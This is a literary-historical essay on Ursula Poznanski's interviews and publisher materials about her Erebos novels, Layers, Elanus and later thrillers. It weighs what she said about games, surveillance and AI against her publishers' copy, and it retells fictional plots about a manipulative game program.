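# Ursula Poznanski's interviews on games, data, surveillance and artificial intelligence

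## Ursula Poznanski and the program in the two Erebos novels

Ursula Poznanski, born in Vienna in 1968, is an Austrian writer of thrillers for teenagers and adults. Lison and Standke (2025) recount in *Ursula Poznanski*, a volume of essays on her work, that she studied law, Japanese and theatre, among other subjects, took walk-on parts at the Vienna State Opera and then spent years as a medical journalist before turning to fiction. Her breakthrough was *Erebos* (2010), a thriller about a computer game that sends its players out to commit crimes. In 2011 a panel of young readers gave it the youth jury's prize of the German Youth Literature Award. By 2019 Loewe Verlag, her German publisher, was reporting translations into 34 languages and a million copies sold on the German market, though its information sheet for *Erebos 2* puts the sales at 880,000.

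The sequel, *Erebos 2*, came out on 14 August 2019. Publishers, journalists and scholars have asked Poznanski about the games, smartphones, data collection and artificial intelligence behind the two books. Knowing the plots makes her answers easier to understand, because the game inside the novels ("the program" from here on) works differently in 2019 than it did in 2010.

### How the program works in *Erebos*

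In the opening chapters of Poznanski's first novel about the program, *Erebos* (2010), sixteen-year-old Nick Dunmore notices that his friends at a London school skip basketball training, turn up exhausted and press flat square packages on one another in the corridors. Each package holds a DVD containing the program. Before a classmate called Brynne hands Nick his, she asks whether he has his own computer in his own room and whether his parents go through his things. Then she makes him promise to show the disc to nobody. Another boy has already asked Emily, the girl Nick is in love with, similar questions, and she turned him down. Recruits are therefore screened before they install the program, in a way that favours teenagers who can play unobserved.

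Nick's computer is offline when he starts playing. A dead man by a campfire greets his character. Nick expects scripted lines, but when he types a question, he gets an answer that fits it. Later the program prompts him for his name. He tries Gargoyle, which he uses in other games, then Simon White, then Thomas Martinson, and the program rejects all three. When he finally types his real name, voices whisper it back through his headphones. The chapter doesn't explain how the program recognizes it. The program could have found it in the mail software on the same computer, which contains Nick's full name. Nick doesn't think of this, and he keeps playing even though he feels watched.

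Next come four rules, and Nick has to accept each in turn:

1. Every player has one chance. If the character dies or the player breaks a rule, it is over.
2. Players must be alone when they play. They never mention their real name inside the game or their character's name outside it.
3. The content is secret. Players may talk to one another at campfires inside the game, but never to friends or family about it, and never on the internet.
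4. Players keep the DVD safe and copy it only when the messenger, a gaunt rider with yellow eyes, tells them to.

These rules give the program much of its control over the players. *Lösungen zu Erebos*, an answer key for teachers from QUA-LiS NRW, the school institute of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, explains the purpose of each. Secrecy makes the game alluring and stops players from comparing notes. Players who don't know which classmate is behind which character can't tell who else is acting on orders. Having only one chance raises the pressure to obey. Because players copy the game only when told to, the program decides who joins.

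Promotion to a higher level often depends on a task in the real world. To reach level 2, Nick has a day to carry a box across north London and hide it by a viaduct. To reach level 3, he copies the disc and recruits a new player. Later he takes Brynne to a café, and after that he secretly photographs a couple in a car park and uploads the pictures. Each player gets only one piece of a job, which looks like a minor errand, so Nick learns only eventually that he has hidden a pistol.

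Rewards can work the same way, with the program granting one player's wish by giving orders to others. Nick wishes that Emily would break up with her boyfriend, Eric Wu. Soon afterwards a player called Aisha falsely accuses Eric of sexual harassment, and two other players back her up as supposed witnesses.

The novel reveals the purpose of the errands only at the end. *Unterrichtsmaterialien zu Ursula Poznanski* (Stenzel, 2010), teaching notes that Loewe issued with the novel, explains the solution in full. A brilliant game developer, cheated and ruined by a competitor, built the program to have that competitor murdered, then killed himself. He left his son, Adrian, to hand out the first copies and forbade him to play. The fantasy landscape is a disguised map of London, in which hedges and rivers stand for tube lines and the enemy's fortress for a real office building. All the spying, rewarding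 and testing served to find players who would go through with a killing. Helen, a classmate bullied for her looks, very nearly does. In *Erebos*, the program has only the aim its maker gave it, and he can't call it off because he is dead.

### The pills in the teapot

The program orders Nick to dissolve some tablets in the teapot of his English teacher, Mr Watson, who disapproves of the program and has been gathering information about it. At the last moment Nick decides against it and throws the tablets into a wastepaper basket. The program detects this and shuts him out of the game. His character, a dark elf called Sarius, is dead, the red E has vanished from his screen, and reinstalling from the disc doesn't work.

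How can a game on a home computer know about a wastepaper basket at school? No camera comes into it. In Stenzel's account another player had the task of checking on Nick, and that is how the program learns what became of the pills. (The English synopsis in Loewe's 2019 brochure muddles this. It has the other player "control" Nick, an over-literal rendering of the German *kontrollieren*, which here means to check up on someone.)

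The program's second source of information is the players' computers. According to QUA-LiS NRW, it checks IP addresses, monitors mail and chats, stores the web pages that players visit and collects what it can find about them online. Nick gets a shock when he looks the game up on the internet and his computer detects the search. But much of the program's information comes from teenagers informing on each other. The answer key lists some of their reports, which cover one boy's hobbies and fear of heights, two girls' breakdowns, who has been talking to whom, and the fact that Watson is asking questions. It also has pupils work out what the program must have asked about Nick to learn his birthday and that he wants a particular band's T-shirt in XXL. Such details allow the program to bribe or frighten people and to work out who is pliable enough for the last task.

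Within the story, expulsion is the worst thing that can happen to a player, though it sounds like a mild punishment for refusing to drug a teacher. A boy called Greg, shut out for missing a deadline, offers Nick twenty pounds for a new copy and turns aggressive when he doesn't get one. Nick weeps over the loss of his character, Sarius, and for a while regrets having spared Mr Watson.

### What changes in *Erebos 2*

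Kalafudra, an Austrian blogger who liked the first novel, wondered why its teenagers made so little use of technology. They phone each other, hardly text and never seem to be on Facebook. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Nick is about to open his Facebook page when his brother messages him. But the program does spread on disc, and players have to sit at a computer to use it, limits that no longer apply in *Erebos 2*.

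*Erebos 2* takes place ten years later, when Nick has a job and a degree to finish. One day a red E icon appears on his phone, though he has not installed it, according to the description of the audio version on the book-tracking and rating site The StoryGraph. The same icon appears on the phone of Derek, a sixteen-year-old who is only briefly suspicious. He is bullied at school and has difficulties at home. In Loewe Verlag's summary of the novel, the program feels like an ally to him, and he puts up with its odd demands.

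In the same summary, the program controls and monitors every device around Nick and interferes with his job, his studies and his relationship. A reader who signs as meganchapterss adds that it now listens and watches, so it catches disobedience sooner. According to this review, the program's tasks go as far as making teenagers run away from home and write suicide letters. One reader's review is weak evidence for details, but it agrees with the publisher about the program's reach. In the 2010 novel, the program needed another pupil to find out about the pills, which a phone that listens and watches could have made unnecessary.

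The larger change is that Nick can no longer quit freely. In the first book, the program tells him at the start that he can stop whenever he likes, and it controls him by threatening to shut him out. In the second, ignoring it brings immediate punishment, and according to a later blurb from Loewe Verlag, it will not simply let him go this time. Nick, who once cried over his expulsion, now plays because he has no choice. Derek is closer to the Nick of the first novel because he wants to play. He realizes too late that he has become a playing piece himself. Loewe's summaries don't reveal what the program is after this time.

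Press comments on the sequel focus on how close its technology is to reality. In excerpts that Loewe Verlag selected for its page, Tilman Spreckelsen of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* compares Poznanski to Jules Verne because she imagines existing technology taken one step further, and Rolf Brockschmidt of the *Tagesspiegel* is left wondering what AI can really do.

Loewe Verlag's page for a third novel, *Erebos (Vol. 3)*, dates it to 14 August 2025, and the German library catalogue HeBIS also lists it. In the novel, Nick is drawn back in as Sarius. Lison and Standke, writing the same year, refer to "Erebos 1-3" and class the series as fiction about games that manipulate reality and about the abuse of technology.

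### Addiction or data: how readers took the first book

Stenzel's 2010 notes for teachers focus on addiction. Pupils can write an addiction diary for Helen, who ends up in psychiatric care, or debate whether anyone can prevent gaming addiction, and most of the websites and broadcasts Stenzel recommends are also about addiction. Stenzel does insist that the novel never condemns computer games wholesale, and Kalafudra was relieved to find the same. One academic reading ties the addiction more closely to artificial intelligence. On this view, the program processes what its players like and want, and they cling to their virtual selves until they deny their real ones. The program can then send them out to commit violence, and they can escape only by seeing that violence for what it is, as Nick does.

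That is a little generous to Nick. Stenzel, too, writes that he gets out when the game's intrusions become too threatening, and so can draw a line. Nick does draw a line over the teapot, but it is the program that ends the game. He first tries to get back in, and turns against the program afterwards.

Stenzel had treated the novel as a book about addiction, but other readers have been more interested in the information the program holds. The answer key from North Rhine-Westphalia, whose reading list includes an April 2015 newspaper article on AI and big data, connects the novel to companies that build customer profiles and employers who look up applicants' private photos. The German Foundation for Reading called the book "a parable of omniscient technology in the hands of influential wire-pullers" and thought this highly topical in the age of Big Data. Loewe printed that verdict in its 2019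 brochure to help sell a sequel about smartphones. Still, the answer key suggests that some readers had begun to find data collection in *Erebos* without being prompted by *Erebos 2*. If Poznanski talks more about data in 2019 than in 2010, this may be partly because people had started asking about it.

### Interviews and publisher's copy

Who asked the questions affects how to read everything Poznanski is on record as saying. In a publisher's interview, written up and issued by a publisher of her books, the answers are good evidence of what she was content to have in print under her name. But the questions are meant to sell a book, so a worry may be missing only because nobody raised it. An independent interview, led by a journalist, broadcaster, blogger, podcaster or scholar, can follow up an answer or move beyond the book, so it is a better source for views Poznanski holds apart from a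 plot. Publisher's copy (blurbs, slogans, synopses) is not a statement by her, even where it sounds like one. Loewe Verlag wrote both the claim that Poznanski thought the time was ripe for *Erebos 2* and the invitation in the 2019 brochure to imagine the harm the program could do through smartphones that are always online. The same brochure prints a short publisher's interview alongside its slogans, and it is easy to quote one as the other. Copy also exaggerates. On Loewe's page for *Erebos*, the program orders Nick to kill someone, apparently a reference to the episode with the tablets and the teapot, but in Loewe's own teaching notes the tablets are sleeping pills.

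## Interviews issued by Poznanski's publishers

Shortly before *Erebos 2* came out in August 2019, Loewe Verlag produced an English-language brochure to interest foreign publishers in the translation rights. One page, headed "Asking Ursula Poznanski", is a four-question interview about writing for teenagers, manipulation, the youth jury's prize and her research for *Erebos*. The interview doesn't mention the sequel.

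### Research for the first novel

Poznanski says she did much of her research at the computer, mainly on blogs and on websites about addiction, and that there is more material than one would imagine. She made up the game world herself, using typical elements of a role-playing game, such as characters and quests. She adds, "I've never played myself though." She probably means role-playing games, which she has just been talking about, but she could mean computer games in general.

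Kirkus, in a review that Loewe quotes in the same brochure, praised the novel's "thoroughly credible gaming". Poznanski had learned about gaming second-hand, partly from people for whom it had gone wrong. That fits a book in which players stop sleeping and a boy weeps over a dark elf, but it explains less about the other half of the plot, in which software understands typed questions and gathers information on its players. Loewe didn't ask about the software, though it writes in its description of the novel that such a game isn't technically possible "(yet?)". It is unclear whether Poznanski read up on artificial intelligence or data collection before 2010.

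Poznanski also leaves technology out of her answer about manipulation. She believes people face manipulation constantly, in every part of life, and gives the examples of what they should find beautiful and how they should define themselves. She says strong expectations surround everyone, although nobody presents them as requirements. On this view, the program deliberately does to one teenager at a time what social expectations do to everybody. The English is clumsy and may be a translation, so the exact wording is not strong evidence. But Loewe had asked only why manipulation is an important topic in her books, and Poznanski raised the example of beauty herself.

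All of this may be older than 2019. Poznanski talks about winning the prize, so the answers can't be earlier than 2011, but Loewe's opening question about the book's "comet-like rise" sounds odd for a novel that had been out for nine years. Loewe also seems to have reused text elsewhere in the brochure. Its description of *Erebos* almost exactly matches one in a teacher's guide, probably from around 2012, to the English translation. Poznanski's answer about the prize (a fantastic moment, quite unexpected, and special because it came from the young readers she writes for) also reappears with small changes in a Dutch leaflet from about 2020. Her publishers may have shared her answers with one another. The lack of any mention of smartphones therefore isn't good evidence that they didn't interest her in 2019.

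A letter to readers has a firmer date. Poznanski signed it for Annick Press, which published *Erebos* in Canada and the United States in February 2012. The letter is an advertisement with a prize draw, not an interview, but in it she explains what she had in mind. She wanted to write about "world-changing", or stepping through a portal into a new world, and about what happens if a real world and a virtual one start merging. The tone is cheerful, and she warns readers to beware of scorpions, refrain from petting the sheep and watch out for the messenger with the yellow eyes. She doesn't mention addiction, which is unsurprising in a letter inviting people into the world of the game.

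### Data glasses, 2015

Loewe asked Poznanski much more about technology when it was promoting *Layers*, a thriller about glasses that manipulate how their wearers perceive reality. The German press kit for the novel contains a long interview for journalists. The kit dates from July 2015, a month before the novel came out.

Poznanski traces the beginnings of *Layers* to autumn 2013. She needed Google Glass, Google's computer spectacles, only to know that such devices existed and for some basic technical details. Her fictional glasses can do "a bit more". She ruled out a smartphone or tablet because the plot required the wearer's whole field of vision. She had no experience of augmented reality, which lays computer-generated images or information over a view of the real world, and thought it was still in its infancy, but she was curious to see how it would develop. The uses she thought of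 were friendly ones. Travellers could use the glasses as a guide, a translator and a navigation device, which would especially help people with a sense of direction as miserable as her own.

Loewe also asked what risks she saw. Her main concern was other people's privacy. Someone wearing data glasses could film people without their knowledge or, if recognising individuals were allowed, learn personal details about strangers.

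This is the clearest answer about surveillance in these publisher's interviews, and it predates *Erebos 2* by four years. It is narrower than it first appears, because Poznanski describes the danger in the first person, as something that happens when "I" use the glasses. The intruder is therefore an ordinary user, and she doesn't mention the company that makes the glasses and might keep the recordings. She might have gone on to discuss it, but Loewe's next question was about a character.

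That character, Raoul Bornheim, believes it is permissible to harm individuals if the community benefits. Poznanski finds in Aristotle the basic idea that the common good comes before the individual's, but says Bornheim takes it much too far. She finds this worse because he alone decides, quite arbitrarily, what the common good is. Her objection here is to a person having too much power over others, and it would apply even without the glasses.

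The press kit also adds to her comments on manipulation in the brochure. When Loewe suggested that manipulation was the great theme of her books for young people, Poznanski replied that it was one of them, but that she had never planned it. It "happened" to her, which she takes as a sign that the subject is on her mind. She says a thriller writer also has to be manipulative to some extent, so that readers follow false trails, don't find the solution too early and keep reading, and that in a way there is no other means of creating suspense. So Poznanski doesn't treat manipulation as an evil in itself. Unlike Nick, who has no idea what the program is using him for, her readers have chosen a thriller and know roughly what to expect.

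Loewe's own text in the kit has a much more alarmed tone than the interview. In the author's biography, Loewe asks when technical surveillance becomes a mere instrument of power, and how transparent people want to make themselves. It connects these questions to the earlier *Eleria* trilogy, then places *Layers* in the same context of ever more advanced surveillance. This is publisher's copy, but it shows that Loewe was already presenting Poznanski as a writer about surveillance in 2015, well before it had a sequel to *Erebos* to promote.

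### A drone that follows a phone, 2016

The next thriller, *Elanus*, centres on a drone. In Lemniscaat's summary of the Dutch edition, a boy called Jona sends it out every night to collect his enemies' secrets, which he plans to use against them later. Loewe Verlag promoted the German original with a page of questions and answers, *3 Fragen an* ("3 questions for"). The publisher invited recipients to present the book to their readers and offered review copies and cover images on request.

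The page gives the publication date as 22 August without a year, but the year must be 2016. Loewe Verlag's July 2015 list of Poznanski's books includes the forthcoming *Layers* but not *Elanus*, and its information sheet for *Elanus* reports 100,000 copies sold by June 2017.

Poznanski usually can't say where her ideas come from, but this time she more or less knew. She had read an article about Amazon's plans to deliver parcels by drone, in America, she thought. As she remembered it, the company could do this by locating customers through their mobile phone numbers. This gave her the idea of a drone that follows the owner of a phone. "The idea fascinated me at once," she says in German, though she adds that the story around it was another matter.

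The convenience of parcels that find their customer caught her attention, and she saw that the same technique would let someone follow a person. Her account is good evidence of how she turns technology news into a plot, but she gives no opinion on drones or on watching other people, and Loewe didn't ask for one. She was also recalling an article from memory, so her account isn't a reliable description of Amazon's system.

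The other two questions are about reading. Poznanski says that some teenagers, especially girls, read anyway, while others have to be baited with a subject that interests them, characters they want to follow and a story whose secret they want to uncover. She then compares reading with YouTube, computer games and television, which fill many young people's free time. She argues that a book produces a more intense experience than a film because readers cast the parts and design the locations themselves. She doesn't explain why this argument about films should hold for games, where players also make choices and, in the program's case, create their own characters. She thinks that people who don't read are missing something, but she doesn't call games harmful or addictive here.

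### The Dutch leaflet and the reason for a sequel

Lemniscaat, Poznanski's Dutch publisher, produced an undated leaflet for young readers when it published *Erebos 2* as *Erebos ontwaakt* ("Erebos awakens"). According to Lemniscaat, the sequel had been on the German bestseller list for a year without a break, which points to August 2020 or later. The leaflet also lists forty things to do if you suddenly have to stay indoors on your own, which fits the first year of the Covid pandemic. Some of the text is evidently older, because Lemniscaat writes that *Erebos* has appeared in 22 languages, while Loewe had already counted 32 in 2015.

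Only four of the leaflet's thirteen questions touch on games or technology. Poznanski no longer remembers exactly how she got the idea for *Erebos*, but she had carried it around for a long time, at first only as "a book about a malicious game". The rest developed gradually around the question of what happens when a game enters its players' real lives. Her 2012 letter to North American readers describes a similar idea in reverse, with the player stepping through a portal into the game.

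Lemniscaat then asks whether she is never afraid of being spied on when she works at a computer. "No," she answers, though she does often wonder what Facebook knows about her. She doesn't imagine anyone watching her at her desk, but she suspects that a company whose service she uses has collected information about her. She had been using Facebook for years. Loewe's 2015 press kit mentions that she kept in close contact with readers through her profile there, and Lemniscaat points its young readers to her Instagram account. Lemniscaat doesn't follow up on the remark, so the interview doesn't show how much the matter bothered her or whether she did anything about it.

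Poznanski says she would probably play the program herself, out of pure curiosity. She would be an elf like Nick, or perhaps a dwarf, but certainly not a barbarian, and she would choose a bow and arrow because she prefers to fight from a distance. Both question and answer are playful, so the exchange is little evidence of how dangerous she thinks such a game would be. It does suggest that principle was not the reason she had never played.

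The most useful answer in the leaflet explains why Poznanski wrote a sequel. It must date from around the time of *Erebos 2*, because the question refers to ten years of requests for one. She says she first thought the story was complete, with every question answered and no mystery left. But technology had since advanced and changed people's lives so much that a game like Erebos could intrude on its players' lives in many new ways.

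Poznanski explains the sequel as a novelist would, saying that the old plot was exhausted and new technology offered material for another. Her answer doesn't show whether the technology alarmed her or she was simply pleased to have found a story, and she doesn't name smartphones, data collection or any particular company. Lemniscaat also steered her towards what had changed by asking why now was the moment. The first book's sales and requests from readers were commercial grounds for a sequel too, but a publisher's leaflet is an unlikely place to discuss them.

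Towards the end of the interview, Lemniscaat asks what one thing readers should take away from her books. Poznanski hopes they will remember an exciting story whose characters came to feel like friends, and that she has made them think. She doesn't say what about, and she doesn't take the opportunity to warn teenagers about their phones.

### Smartphones and AI in the publisher's copy

The warnings about smartphones come from Loewe, which also came to attribute one of its own slogans to Poznanski. In its brochure, Loewe writes that "our media has changed immensely" and that it is time for Erebos to use that. Loewe repeats the line in a later information sheet, which already advertises the sequel as a number one bestseller, but there it is Poznanski who thinks the time has come. Loewe's German blurb also lists apps that the program might use, including WhatsApp and Instagram. Poznanski's answer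 to Lemniscaat shows that she did see an opportunity in new technology, so Loewe did not invent this view for her.

Artificial intelligence doesn't come up in any of these interviews, even though the program in the first novel already holds conversations with its players. The label "KI-Thriller" (KI is the German abbreviation for AI) comes from Loewe Verlag's advertising for the third novel. Poznanski did discuss the use of AI when Lison and Standke interviewed her in December 2024 for their volume of essays.

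## Interviews in the press, at book fairs and with scholars

Independent interviewers have also asked Poznanski about her career and working habits. In June 2012 Sabine Hoß interviewed her for the book site *Bücher leben!*. The interview covers how Poznanski got into print, starting in 2001 when the Austrian publisher Dachs accepted a children's book. Her first novel for teenagers didn't suit the market, so she wrote *Erebos* instead.

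Lison and Standke add that she discussed and worked out her first ideas for *Erebos* in seminars that Olaf Kutzmutz taught at the Bundesakademie in Wolfenbüttel, a German academy for arts education. She was particularly influenced by a project there in which the novelist Andreas Eschbach and Klaus N. Frick, chief editor of the science fiction series *Perry Rhodan*, gave participants 44 hours to develop a plot ready for print. *Erebos* therefore owes something to a manuscript that publishers didn't want and to training in how to build a plot. Poznanski may also have been worried about technology, but these origins make it risky to read the novel as a warning she set out to give.

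Poznanski's letter for the North American edition of February 2012 was publicity, but it is more specific about the danger. She imagines a game that somebody designed to exploit its player for "a vicious plan". She doesn't suggest that software might form aims of its own.

### Talks about writing, 2022 and 2023

Poznanski told Christine Knödler in a June 2022 interview for the podcast *freigeistern* that she would call a book about her life as an author "Sitzen, denken, tippen" (sit, think, type). Lison and Standke, who quote the remark, treat it as a joke that understates how much she produces.

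Tischer (2023) also starts from Poznanski's output in *Ursula Poznanski über »Böses Licht« und das Schreiben für Erwachsene und Jugendliche*, a conversation on stage at the Leipzig Book Fair. Wolfgang Tischer, of the German literary website literaturcafe.de, introduces her as the author of two bestsellers a year, one for teenagers and one for adults. They discuss how that division came about and how the two kinds of book differ.

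### Artificial intelligence, 2024 and 2025

Lison and Standke interviewed Poznanski in December 2024. In the introduction to their volume, they list the topics as her writing process, the places where she likes to write, her sources of inspiration, her view of the use of AI and her novels with the thriller writer Arno Strobel, but they don't summarise her view of AI. Since the other topics all concern how she works, "use" probably refers to AI as a tool for writers rather than as a danger. The volume also includes a chapter by Johannes Thiele on using AI for text, images and music in lessons on *Erebos*.

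Poznanski spoke about AI again on the last day of the Leipzig Book Fair in March 2025. Tischer (2025), *Ursula Poznanski über ihre Thriller »Die Burg« und »Teufels Tanz«*, is a recording of that conversation, which covers her love of the fair, her two latest thrillers and her attitude to artificial intelligence. Tischer doesn't describe that attitude in the announcement, or specify whether they discussed AI as a writing tool, a danger or both.

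One of the two thrillers could easily have raised the question of danger. In *Die Burg* ("The Castle", 2024), a billionaire called Nevio restores a half-ruined castle and turns its secret passages, crypts and dungeons into an escape game, which an AI tailors to each group of visitors. According to the e-book's blurb, he invites a mixed group of experts to test it, and none of them suspects what the AI is up to. Like the program, this AI adapts a game to its players, but here they are physically inside the game.

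The publisher calls *Die Burg* a "KI-Thriller" in its copy on Schweitzer Online, a label Loewe also used for the third *Erebos* novel. The label shows what publishers thought would sell, but it is poor evidence of what Poznanski fears, since a thriller needs a threat whether or not its author worries about it.

Loewe also labels its books "garantiert ohne KI" (guaranteed without AI). This is the publisher's promise about how it makes books, not a statement by Poznanski, and it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Whether a novelist writes with AI also doesn't show whether they worry about where it is heading.

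Another of her thrillers, *Das Signal* ("The Signal"), features a more ordinary technology, the GPS tracker. In the publisher's copy on Schweitzer Online, a young interior designer, Viola Decker, loses a leg in an accident and is stuck on the ground floor of a remote old house with a taciturn nurse. Her husband is attentive but seems in no hurry to adapt the building. The slogan describes someone who expects answers from a GPS tracker and ends up somewhere much darker. As with the data glasses in *Layers* and the drone in *Elanus*, a private person appears to be doing the surveillance, rather than a company collecting data.
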